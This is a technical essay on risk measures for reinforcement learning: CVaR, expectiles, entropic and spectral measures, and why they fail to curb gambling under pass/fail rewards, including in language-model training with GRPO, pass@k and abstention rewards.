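A distortion risk measure changes the probabilities and then takes an ordinary average. It replaces each cumulative probability P(G ≤ x) with g(P(G ≤ x)), where g is an increasing function that runs from 0 to 1. For CVaR at 10%, g multiplies each cumulative probability by 10, capped at 1. C's chance of −20 therefore rises from 2% to 20%, and its mean falls to 4.

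The two definitions are closely related because the spectrum is the slope of g, φ(u) = g′(u). A distortion measure is spectral, and therefore coherent, when g is concave. A convex g gives more weight to good outcomes and makes the agent risk-seeking. VaR is also a distortion measure, with a g that jumps from 0 to 1.

### Expectiles, certainty equivalents and prospect theory

Spectral measures have a property called comonotonic additivity, which some other coherent measures, such as entropic value at risk (EVaR), lack. It means that if two returns always rise and fall together, the value of their sum equals the sum of their values. Shigeo Kusuoka showed in 2001 that, under mild conditions, every law-invariant coherent measure is the lowest value given by some set of spectral measures, so all such measures can be built from CVaRs.

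Expectiles are also coherent without being spectral. An expectile is the number e at which w times the average shortfall below e equals the average excess above e. It is the mean when w = 1 and is risk-averse when w is above 1. With w = 4, the expectile of B solves 4 × 0.1 × e = 0.9 × (10 − e), which gives e = 6.92. The expectile of C is 7.74.

Other families start from a utility or loss function. Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle's optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) is

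OCE(G) = max over η of {η + E[u(G − η)]}.

The agent takes η as a guaranteed amount and applies the utility u to the remainder. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) shows how different choices of u produce familiar objectives. Setting u to −1/α times the shortfall gives CVaR, and setting u(t) = (exp(βt) − 1)/β with β below 0 gives the entropic measure.

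A quadratic utility that stays flat after its peak gives a truncated version of mean minus variance, which restores monotonicity. With λ = 0.5, the option that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance scores 0.5 instead of −7.5, so the agent no longer chooses a guaranteed 0 over it.

For a return G, utility-based shortfall risk is the highest target m for which the average loss, E[l(m − G)], stays within a set limit. The entropic measure uses an exponential loss and a limit of 1. An expectile uses a limit of 0 and a loss that rises by w for each point the return is below the target and falls by 1 for each point above it.

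Cumulative prospect theory (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes how people actually choose. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) covers it as an objective for agents. The theory measures gains and losses from a reference point, weights losses more heavily than gains, and distorts cumulative probabilities so that rare, extreme gains and losses count for more. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a 1% chance of winning counts as 5.5%, and a 1% chance of 100 is worth about as much as a certain 3.7. The theory violates translation invariance because of the reference point, and diversification because of the extra weight on rare gains. It suits an agent that has to predict or match human choices, but it would also make the agent favor gambles with a small chance of a large gain.

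### How far each measure distrusts the odds

Every coherent measure equals the lowest mean an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities within certain limits. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) states this result for costs. Under CVaR, the adversary can multiply any probability by up to 1/α. An expectile limits the ratio between the largest and smallest multipliers to w. EVaR limits the relative entropy between the new distribution and the original to log(1/α).

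These limits have very different effects on C:

| Measure | Adversary's probability of −20 | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 9.4 |
| Expectile, w = 4 | 7.5% | 7.74 |
| CVaR at 10% | 20% | 4 |
| EVaR at 10% | 73.5% | −12.05 |

The designer can use this to choose α. If the true chance of disaster could be as high as 10% instead of the estimated 2%, the adversary must be able to multiply that probability by 5, which is exactly the limit under CVaR at 20%. EVaR at the same level is much more pessimistic because its limit applies to the whole distribution, so the adversary can concentrate on one rare outcome.

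### Learning from samples

An agent can estimate law-invariant measures from observed returns alone, as *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes, but the number of samples needed can vary greatly. In the analysis of *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, one relevant quantity is the steepest slope of the utility u, because a steep slope magnifies errors. The slope is 1 for the mean, 1/α for CVaR, 1 + 2λH for the truncated variance penalty and exp(|β|H) for the entropic measure, where H bounds the range of returns. With H = 100, the slope is 10 for CVaR at 10%, 101 for the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, and about 22,000 for the entropic measure with β = −0.1.

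An expectile minimizes an average squared error in which errors from returns below the estimate count w times as much, so an agent can learn it by ordinary regression. CVaR has no such error function of its own, so the agent has to learn the threshold η along with it.

Ruszczyński and Zhang avoid thresholds by drawing a small batch of N possible next states and using the worst, or a blend of the worst and the average. This estimates the dual power measure without bias, and even N = 2 makes the agent risk-averse. But they apply the measure again at every step, and their bound on the total performance lost while learning grows as Nᴴ⁻¹, where H is now the number of steps. With N = 2, the bound at least doubles with each extra step.

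*Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning using expectiles, shortfall risk and optimized certainty equivalent risk* (Gupte, Pachal and colleagues, 2026) derives policy gradients for all three families in much the same way. The agent runs a batch of episodes and estimates a threshold from their returns. It then weights each episode by the loss function applied to the distance between the episode's return and the threshold. For expectiles and shortfall risk, it also divides by the average slope of the loss.

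The ten returns from the last section show how expectile training differs from CVaR training. Their expectile with w = 4 is about −3.44. Before the final division, the return of −20 gets a weight of −66.25 and the return of −5 gets −6.25. The other eight get positive weights between 3.44 and 13.44, so good episodes directly reinforce the actions that led to them. With CVaR at 20%, only the worst episode had a nonzero weight.

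Gupte and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of their gradient estimates shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of episodes in a batch. They also prove that their method converges to a point where the gradient is close to zero, though the policy there might not be optimal.

They tested six objectives on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to move its tip to a target:

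| Objective | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expectile | −2.29 | 0.11 |
| Shortfall risk, quadratic loss | −2.48 | 0.11 |
| Entropic | −4.41 | 0.36 |
| Mean-variance | −6.86 | 0.90 |
| Risk-neutral (REINFORCE) | −8.07 | 1.25 |
| CVaR | −9.77 | 1.83 |

If training had worked equally well for every objective, the risk-neutral agent would have had the highest mean. That agent used REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, and updated its policy after every episode, while the risk-sensitive agents used batches of 100 and a learning rate 20 times as high. The ranking probably reflects how well each method trained more than the merits of the risk measures.

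### Spectral measures against CVaR

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, train an agent on any spectral measure by alternating two steps. They first estimate the distribution of returns under the current policy and use it to build a concave utility function, whose slope at each return equals the spectrum's weight at that return's rank. They then train the policy to maximize the average of this utility. For CVaR, the utility has a single bend, at the threshold η. Other spectra need many bends, so searching over all of them for the best starting point is impractical. Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never decreases between rounds, but not that it reaches the best possible value.

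In their lunar-lander task, wind made the landings unpredictable. The agent with an equal blend of the mean and the CVaR at 20% did better on both measures than the agent that optimized the CVaR alone:

| Training objective | Lander: mean | Lander: worst 20% | Trading: mean | Trading: worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27.4 | −8.1 | 1.43 | −1.36 |
| Equal blend | 31.7 | −2.9 | 1.11 | −0.68 |
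| CVaR at 20% | 22.3 | −13.5 | 0.56 | −0.21 |

Moghimi and Ku attribute this partly to the blend avoiding blindness to success, since it also learns from good landings. The lander results varied a lot between the five training runs, with standard deviations of 11 to 21 points. In a simpler trading task, each agent did best on its own objective, and the blend had a higher mean but less protection. The blend's advantage on the lander therefore seems to come from easier training.

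*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* found a similar gain in stability when agents learned from a fixed dataset to divide a portfolio between shares, gold and cash. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On market data from a later period, pure CVaR training scored 33.2 for the worst fifth of episodes, with a standard deviation of 40.6 across runs. Giving the mean a weight of 0.2 lowered the score to 30.7 and the standard deviation to 15.9.

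Blending doesn't always help. A simulated hopping robot that learned from a fixed dataset scored 43.4 on its worst fifth of episodes with a blended objective, compared with 56.6 under risk-neutral training. The paper suggests that noisy estimates of the lowest quantiles can cause such losses. The same objective raised a simulated walking robot's score from 69.8 to 81.9.

### Matching the measure to the task

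If returns are roughly normal, the choice of family makes little difference. *Coherent measurement of factor risks* notes that, apart from the mean, the usual measures then differ only by a constant factor. For example, CVaR at 10% is the mean minus 1.75 standard deviations, and any other law-invariant coherent measure changes only the multiplier. The choice matters for returns like those of C, which include a rare disaster.

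Monotonicity is the hardest axiom to give up, because training will find dominated policies if the objective rewards them. Scaling is most useful when the units of reward are arbitrary, because the designer then has no basis for choosing β. If the reward is in money and large losses do disproportionate harm, the entropic measure or shortfall risk may fit better. Diversification matters to a designer who adds up the results of many agents or tasks. For a single agent, a more serious problem with VaR is that it does not account for how bad the worst outcomes are.

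A designer should also consider how the agent's attitude to risk will change during an episode. In one of Moghimi and Ku's examples, the objective starts as 70% CVaR at level 40% and 30% CVaR at level 80%. After one step, the levels fall to 25% and 70% if the agent is in the state with better prospects, making it more cautious, and rise to 50% and about 87% if it is in the worse state, making it bolder. This change follows from judging the episode as a whole, but it may be unacceptable for an agent that should stay equally careful after bad luck.

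A nested measure keeps the level of caution fixed, but it can be hard to optimize. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) gives an example in which the gradient of a nested objective is zero even though the policy is arbitrarily far from optimal.

Finally, a designer must be able to understand the objective and set its parameters. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a blend of the mean and a tail measure partly because a single weight controls the trade-off between them. Concrete choices can help a designer set that weight. For example, a blend of the mean and the CVaR at 10% ranks C above the sure payment A until the CVaR has about 81% of the weight. A designer who would rather have A therefore needs to put much more weight on the tail than an equal blend does, even though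 an equal blend may sound cautious.

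## Can a risk measure curb gambling when the reward is only success or failure?

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, near misses and disasters have the same return, so a risk-averse measure gives them the same extra weight.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for scoring at least 8 and 0 otherwise, and it has two policies. The careful policy scores 7 or 9 with equal probability. The reckless policy scores 9 with probability 0.55 and −100 otherwise. The careful policy has a much higher mean score (8, compared with about −40), but the reckless policy earns the reward 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the careful one.

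### The proof

The success probability p fully determines the distribution of a 0/1 reward. A law-invariant risk measure depends only on that distribution, so its value must be some function f(p).

Suppose a second reward has a higher success probability, q, than the first reward's p. The chance of exceeding any level from 0 up to just below 1 is p for the first reward and q for the second. Both rewards always exceed levels below 0 and never exceed 1, so the second dominates the first. A monotone measure can't rank the second lower, so f(q) ≥ f(p). Every monotone, law-invariant measure therefore ranks policies by their success probability, apart from ties.

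Expected utility leads to the same conclusion. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* defines one return as dominating another if its average is at least as high under every increasing function. For a 0/1 reward with success probability p and a utility function u, that average is u(0) + p(u(1) − u(0)), which is linear in p. The shape of u between 0 and 1 makes no difference because no reward falls there.

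The proof doesn't use the other axioms of coherence, so it covers value at risk too. Using the risk measure as a constraint doesn't help either. As a limit on the failure rate tightens, for example, it rules out the careful policy before the reckless one.

### The measures one by one

| Objective | Value as a function of p | Careful (p = 0.5) | Reckless (p = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 0.5 | 0.55 |
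| Entropic, β = −5 | (1/β) log(1 + p(exp(β) − 1)) | 0.137 | 0.158 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | Same formula | 0.620 | 0.665 |
| CVaR at 20% | max(0, (p − 1 + α)/α) | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 60% | Same formula | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| VaR at 50% | 0 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the worst of 4 rewards | p⁴ | 0.063 | 0.092 |
| Mean minus 2 × variance | p − 2p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.055 |

The entropic value increases with p whether β is positive or negative. Its slope is (exp(β) − 1)/β divided by 1 + p(exp(β) − 1). The first expression is positive because exp(β) − 1 has the same sign as β, and the second is positive because it is a weighted average of 1 and exp(β).

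For CVaR, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains only failures until the success rate p exceeds 1 − α. Above that point, failures make up a share 1 − p of all outcomes, and successes fill the rest of the tail. At α = 0.05, the objective doesn't change when an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 90%. The same kind of flat tail stopped learning in Greenberg and colleagues' maze, and a 0/1 reward produces one whenever the failure rate exceeds α. The tie at CVaR 20% gives the agent no reason to switch, but it doesn't favour the careful policy, and it disappears once success rates are high enough. If the careful policy passed 90% of the time and the reckless one 92%, their CVaR 20% values would be 0.5 and 0.6.

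The result doesn't cover the mean-variance objective, because that objective isn't monotone. The variance of a 0/1 reward is p(1 − p), so with λ = 2 the objective equals p(2p − 1). This is negative for every p between 0 and one half, so the agent prefers certain failure to any chance of success in that range. It would turn down the earlier gamble that scored 10 with probability 0.4 and take the sure 6, but it would also hand in nothing rather than make an honest attempt with a 40% chance of passing. The penalty doesn't help with the careful and reckless policies either. Above one half, a higher success rate also means a lower variance, so the reckless policy scores higher for every λ.

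The mean-variance objective increases with the success probability p when the penalty weight λ is at most 1. The Gini deviation of a 0/1 reward equals its variance, p(1 − p), so the two penalties are identical. A standard-deviation penalty is worse because, for any positive λ, the agent prefers certain failure to a success probability below λ²/(1 + λ²), which is 20% for λ = 0.5.

### Paying people in lottery tickets

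Economists have used the same result to design experiments. Many theories assume that people are risk-neutral, so testing one requires subjects who behave that way. Cedric Smith proposed a method in 1961, and Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf put it into practice in 1979. Subjects earn lottery tickets, each of which adds a fixed amount to their chance of winning a single prize. Anyone who wants the prize and calculates the overall odds correctly should maximize the average number of tickets, however much they dislike risking money.

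In *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, Oechssler and Sofianos (2019) tested whether paying 119 people in lottery tickets made them risk neutral. Each ticket added one percentage point to the chance of winning 5 euros. In one task, subjects chose between four coin tosses, which paid 38 tickets on either side, 52 or 28, 72 or 16, and 84 or 0. The third has the highest average, 44 tickets, but only 34% of subjects chose it, while 58% chose one of the two safer options. In a second task, 17% made the choices that maximized their chance of the prize. Earlier studies in the same laboratory, which paid subjects in money, had similar results.

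People can be cautious about an intermediate quantity even when only the final prize matters. An agent trained on a 0/1 reward has no such built-in caution unless the designer includes the intermediate quantity in its objective.

### What language-model training maximizes

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with 0/1 rewards, because a program can check whether an answer is correct. Each sampled answer's weight in the policy gradient then depends only on whether it is correct and how many of the other sampled answers are correct.

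Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that the average update for a question is always a multiple of ∇p, the direction that increases the probability of a correct answer fastest. The multiple is the average gap between the weight of a correct answer and that of an incorrect one. As long as this gap is positive, training climbs some increasing function h(p):

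- REINFORCE gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each incorrect answer 0. It maximizes p itself.
- Rejection sampling averages the update over the correct answers only and skips the question if there are none. It maximizes a function close to log p, and the match improves as the number of answers grows.
- GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. With large groups, it maximizes a function close to 2 arcsin √p.

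GRPO divides the ordinary update, ∇p, by the standard deviation of the reward, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a 0/1 reward with success probability p. The result, ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so this is the function GRPO maximizes. In a group of 16 answers, a correct answer gets a weight of about 3.9 if it is the only correct one, and 1 if half the group is correct.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derives the same function for GRPO. It also shows how to choose any differentiable function of p and find the weights that maximize it, or start from the weights and find the function. For example, some developers multiply GRPO's updates by the failure rate to favour hard questions. The corresponding function is arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)), which still increases with p.

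Davis and Recht point out that, for a single question, every increasing h poses the same optimization problem. If a model could choose between the careful and reckless policies on that question, all three training rules would push it toward the reckless one, differing only in how strongly they push.

### How the transform shifts effort between questions

Training on many questions maximizes the average of h(p) across them, so the slope of h at a question's success rate p determines how much that question counts. The table shows this slope at three success rates. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

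| Objective for each question | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| log p (maximum likelihood) | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Pass@4 | 2.92 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Average of the worst of 4 rewards | 0.004 | 0.5 | 2.92 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

As the last two rows show, a risk-averse measure applied to each question separately concentrates on questions the model already answers well, while pass@4 concentrates on those it answers poorly. This may surprise a designer who expects risk aversion to direct effort to a model's weak points. Pass@4 is risk-seeking because it averages the best of four rewards instead of the worst. If the designer instead applies one measure to the reward from a randomly drawn question, that reward is again 0 or 1, so the measure depends only on the average success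 rate.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for log p, the objective that ordinary supervised training uses, and shows that the gradient of log p is the sum of the pass@k gradients for all k, each divided by k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Averaging the update over the correct answers among N samples keeps the first N terms, so drawing more samples brings the objective itself closer to log p.

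In a test with a million different mazes, a small model trained this way on 4 attempts per maze outperformed one trained with an ordinary policy gradient on 128. On two larger models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, the method matched or improved on GRPO's first-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, it also had a higher chance of at least one success in many attempts than both GRPO and the original model. These gains come from distributing effort better across questions, and the method still increases the probability of success, p, on each one.

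The change in weights can also reduce accuracy. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a question at p = 0.1 by 0.01 and lowers it on a question at p = 0.9 by 0.02. The average success rate falls, but pass@4 rises because it gives the second question almost no weight. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses this mechanism to explain why training on pass@k sometimes lowers pass@1, the success rate on the first attempt. The gradients of pass@1 and pass@k point the same way on any one question, but their averages across questions can conflict when improving the questions that pass@k favours harms the others.

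### When the transform changes the final policy

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over p itself. They note that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum under all of them, where it answers every question correctly with probability 1. For such a model, the choice of h affects only the path training takes to that optimum.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) studies a model that must use the same mix of solution strategies for every question. Suppose one strategy solves three-quarters of the questions, another solves the remaining quarter, and neither solves any of the other's. Maximizing average success leads the model to use only the first strategy, as does maximizing GRPO's objective, even though this makes the remaining quarter unsolvable. Maximizing the average log success probability leads the model to use the first strategy 75% of the time, and maximizing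 pass@4 leads it to do so 59% of the time. Both mixes keep every question solvable, but they lower the first-attempt success rate from 75% to 62.5% and about 55%, respectively.

Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that can answer some questions, every update that raises average success lowers success on at least one question. This loss doesn't occur with a separate policy for each question, which agrees with Davis and Recht's point about flexible models.

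The optimum also changes if training penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, commonly in proportion to the relative entropy between the two. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that under this penalty, maximizing pass@k gives the same policy as maximizing the ordinary reward multiplied by k(1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹, where p\* is the final success probability on the question. The multiplier is the same for every answer to a question, so pass@k changes only how strongly training pushes on each question. The researchers used this result to train with one answer at a time and matched the performance of a method that needs several answers per update.

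These transforms may encourage gambling where careful work rarely succeeds. On a question with a success probability p of 0.05, maximizing log p gives any improvement 20 times the weight it has under REINFORCE. This helps a model learn a difficult method, but it reinforces a lucky guess just as strongly.

### Does adding up several tasks help?

The number of passes across several tasks can take more than two values, so a risk measure can distinguish more outcomes. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) groups questions into bundles for this reason. But if the tasks are independent, maximising a risk measure of the sum still favours a higher success rate on each one.

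This is because each task can be decided by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a pass if the number is below that task's success probability. Raising one of the probabilities can then turn failures into passes but never the reverse. The total number of passes is at least as high for every set of draws, so its new distribution dominates the old one. With a single task, the careful and reckless policies tied at a CVaR of 0 at the 20% level because the worst 20% of outcomes were all failures. Over ten tasks, the careful policy's CVaR is 2.81 passes and the reckless policy's is 3.33, so an agent maximizing CVaR would choose the reckless policy.

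Correlation between task outcomes can reverse which policy ranks higher. Suppose that on two tasks, a reckless policy passes both with probability 0.55 and otherwise fails both, while a careful policy passes each independently with probability 0.5. The reckless policy passes more tasks on average (1.1 against 1), but its CVaR at 50% is 0.2 and the careful policy's is 0.5, so a risk-averse agent using this measure will choose the careful policy. If instead the careful policy's failures came together and the reckless policy's were independent, the CVaR would be 0 for the careful policy and about 0.6 for the reckless one, and risk aversion would strengthen the preference for the reckless policy.

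Correlation between task outcomes is useful when the harm itself causes it. Suppose a score of −100 means that a robot breaks and fails all its remaining tasks. The reckless policy then passes about 1.2 tasks out of ten on average, while the careful one passes 5, so even a risk-neutral agent will choose the careful policy.

### Allowing the agent to abstain

Adding a third outcome also means that a single probability no longer determines the reward's distribution. One common scheme gives a language model 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an attempt is correct with probability p, its average reward is 2p − 1. *TIAR* (2026) explains that a risk-neutral model should therefore abstain when p is below 0.5. Such a model would still choose the reckless policy, which passes 55% of the time.

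Here risk aversion does change the decision. With β = −1, the entropic measure values an attempt above 0 only if p is higher than about 0.73, so below that threshold the agent abstains instead of gambling. CVaR at 50% puts the threshold at 0.75. A designer could get the entropic threshold without a risk measure by raising the reward for abstaining to about 0.46. Neither a risk measure nor a higher reward for abstaining helps when both policies are above the threshold. If the careful policy passed 80% of the time and the reckless one 85%, the agent would again choose the reckless one.

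Abstaining only helps if it scores higher than failing, and most tests of language models don't reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations and finds only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

The reward for abstaining is also hard to tune. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), researchers trained separate models with abstention rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. At −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the model attempted almost every question. At −0.9, the share of questions it attempted fell abruptly. The four higher rewards should produce confidence thresholds of 5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, but the resulting models behaved much alike. *KARL* (2026) describes a more serious failure, in which fixed abstention rewards lead a model to abstain too much early in training and never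 recover.

### Other ways around the proof

A penalty for diverging from a reference model depends on more than the distribution of the reward, so the proof doesn't cover it. Suppose the agent chooses only the policy, chance decides the score, and the reference model is careful 99% of the time. The optimal agent is then reckless 1.6% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 60% of the time with a weight of 0.01. The penalty helps if the reference model is careful, but it discourages a beneficial change just as strongly as a harmful one with the same gain in reward.

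Nested measures can also fail to rank options by p, because they depend on when the agent learns each part of the outcome. Under CVaR at 50%, a single step with a 66% chance of success has a value of 0.32. Two steps that must both succeed, each with an 80% chance, succeed only 64% of the time but have a nested value of 0.36. The two steps therefore rank higher, even though failure is equally bad in both cases.

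The remaining option is to use the underlying score. The average of the worst 20% of scores is 7 for the careful policy and −100 for the reckless one, though in this example the mean score is enough to choose correctly. The grader may only need to recognize a disaster, without measuring its size. If the reward is 1 for a pass, 0 for an ordinary failure and −1 for any score below zero, the careful policy still averages 0.5 and the reckless one drops to 0.1.

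## Does risk aversion curb gambling when the score is graded or relative?

Risk aversion can curb gambling if the designer applies it to the score before the reward rule discards information. In the earlier test with a pass mark of 8, the agent can take a certain 6 or a gamble that scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Under the pass/fail reward, a 6 earns the same as a 0, so CVaR at 80% values the certain 6 at 0 and the gamble at 0.25. Applied to the score, CVaR at 80% values the certain 6 at 6 and the gamble at 2.5, which reverses the ranking.

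Many rewards carry more information about the score than a pass/fail result does. The robot soccer team's reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, but it is the same for a narrow loss and a heavy one.

### Risk aversion about the result

The best policy that McMillen and Veloso found for this reward gambles by attacking when the team is behind. It wins more often than always playing balanced (50% against 44.2%) and loses less often (35% against 44.2%), so its reward stochastically dominates that of balanced play, and no monotone, law-invariant risk measure can rank it lower. For example, the worst half of its results consists of losses (35% of all games) and ties (15%), so its CVaR at 50% is −0.70, compared with −0.88 for balanced play. A variance penalty also favours the gambling policy, which has a higher mean reward and a lower variance (0.83 against 0.88).

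Risk aversion does affect what the team does when the score is level. If a loss is worth 0 and a win is worth 1, a tie is worth 0.5 to a risk-neutral team and 0.73 to a team with exponential utility and β = −1. With one step left and the score level, the team should defend if a tie is worth more than 0.57, which requires a β below about −0.29. But if the team is a goal down, it can only tie or lose, so the reward is binary again and the team attacks whatever its β. Risk aversion about the result therefore makes the team more willing to settle for a tie, but no less willing to risk a heavy defeat.

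### Risk aversion about goals

If the reward is the goal difference, a risk-neutral team always plays balanced, so this change alone stops the gambling.

Suppose the designer also penalizes variance, with weight λ. The variance of the goal difference per step is 0.10 for balanced play, 0.03 for defensive and 0.69 for offensive. A team that must use one play throughout will never choose offensive, which has the lowest mean and the highest variance. When λ is above about 0.14, it will always defend. Defending cuts its chance of losing by six or more goals from about 5.5% to under 2%, but it wins only about 18% of games and loses 64%.

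A team that can see the score may choose differently. The table gives the best play with one step left, calculated from McMillen and Veloso's probabilities. "Any" means all three plays are equally good.

| Objective | 5 behind | 1 behind | Level | 1 ahead | 5 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win/tie/loss reward | Any | Offensive | Balanced | Defensive | Any |
| Entropic value of that reward, β = −1 | Any | Offensive | Defensive | Defensive | Any |
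| Chance of winning | Any | Any | Offensive | Defensive | Any |
| Mean goal difference | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| Entropic value of goal difference, β = −1 | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive |
| CVaR of goal difference with η fixed at 0 | Balanced | Balanced | Defensive | Any | Any |
| Mean goal difference − 0.2 × variance | Balanced | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive | Offensive |

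The last row uses the variance of the final goal difference over the whole match. When the team is five goals ahead, it attacks in order to concede, because conceding would reduce this variance. Baier and colleagues discuss this flaw in variance penalties. A penalty applied separately at each step avoids it.

The exponential objective does not have this flaw, but it makes the team use the same play at every score. That play is defensive if β is below −0.29, offensive if β is above 0.81, and balanced otherwise. A risk-averse team with this objective therefore makes no special effort to equalize, even in the last step, when an attack would raise its chance of a tie from 1% to 25%.

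### Objectives that contain a target

Value at risk (VaR) can reintroduce gambling even when applied to the raw score. The careful policy from the last section scores 7 or 9 with equal probability, and the reckless one scores 9 with probability 0.55 and −100 otherwise. VaR at 50% is 7 for the careful policy and 9 for the reckless one, so the agent chooses the reckless one.

This happens because maximizing a quantile is itself a threshold problem. With VaR at 50%, the agent maximizes the score it can reach at least half the time, no matter how far it falls short otherwise. In Farhi, the target is instead fixed, and the agent maximizes its chance of reaching it. A lower quantile helps only if the disaster is common enough. With VaR at 5%, the agent chooses the careful policy here, but it would choose the reckless one if the chance of −100 were 4%.

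*Ranked Reward* (2018) uses a similar moving target, giving an agent a reward of 1 for beating a chosen percentile of its own recent scores and −1 for falling short. If the scores are normally distributed and the target is the 75th percentile, the agent succeeds 25% of the time. Doubling the spread of its scores without changing their mean would raise its success rate to 37%. With the 25th percentile as the target, halving the spread would raise the rate from 75% to 91%. The choice of percentile therefore determines whether the agent initially benefits from more or less variable scores. The method is meant for combinatorial optimization, where a user can keep the best solution found and discard the rest, so an incentive to gamble may do little harm.

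CVaR also has a threshold, η, but it counts the size of every shortfall. With η fixed at 0 goals, the team is cautious when the score is level and indifferent when it is well ahead. When it is well behind, it is risk-neutral, because each goal changes the shortfall by the same amount. It then has no reason to attack, since attacking lowers the mean. But it would accept a gamble with widely spread outcomes if the mean were even slightly better, so fixing η doesn't guarantee caution after a bad start.

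### Limiting the risk of the score

A designer might keep the pass/fail reward and add a limit on the CVaR of the score. The limit would stop the reckless policy, whose worst 20% of scores average −100, but it is less effective if the agent can make its disasters rarer and larger.

Suppose the CVaR at 20% must be at least 3. A policy that scores 9 except for a 1% chance of −100 meets the limit, with a CVaR of 3.55. A policy that scores 9 except for a 0.01% chance of −10,000 also meets it, with a CVaR of about 4. The second policy's disaster is a hundred times as large and a hundred times as rare, so it subtracts the same amount from the average. An agent rewarded for passing prefers the second policy because it fails less often.

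*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) proves an extreme version of this result for financial traders who care little about how large an extreme loss is, for example because the most they can lose personally is their job. In the model, a trader can buy or sell any payoff, and protection against the very worst market conditions sells for an arbitrarily high multiple of its expected cost. The trader sells protection against ever rarer disasters and uses the proceeds to buy gains everywhere else. Expected shortfall, the usual name for CVaR in finance, stays within its limit because the size of the loss grows no faster than its probability shrinks. The trader can therefore achieve the same maximum expected utility with a limit on expected shortfall or VaR as without one.

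*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) traces the failure to positive scaling. If a trade costs nothing, might make a profit and has a measured risk of zero, which is acceptable, then a trade a thousand times as large also has a measured risk of zero. Armstrong and Brigo show that a limit based on even a modestly concave utility can work in reasonable markets. Such a utility penalizes large losses more than proportionally. With a squared penalty, for example, the expected penalty is 100 for the 1% chance of −100 and 10,000 for the 0.01% chance of −10,000.

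Another remedy is to keep VaR or expected shortfall but apply the limit throughout the trading period instead of only at the start. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds that this makes both measures effective against the same kind of trader.

Most reinforcement-learning agents can't obtain arbitrary payoffs, so the theorem doesn't prove that a CVaR limit would fail for them. The danger is greatest for an agent that can trade frequent small failures for rare large ones, such as a system that skips maintenance.

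### Relative rewards and copying

When two contestants compete for a single prize, each receives a reward of 0 or 1, so a monotone, law-invariant measure again ranks policies by their chance of winning. Suppose a rival's score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent with a mean score of −1 wins 19% of the time if its standard deviation is 0.5 and 38% if it is 3. An agent with a mean of 1 wins 81% and 62% of the time, respectively. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, similarly conclude that contestants should maximize variability when in a weak position and minimize it when in a strong one, although a moderate amount is sometimes best in between.

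For larger contests, *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that each contestant should take more risk and make its results less correlated with those of its rivals when fewer than half the contestants win, and should take less risk and make its results more correlated with theirs when more than half win.

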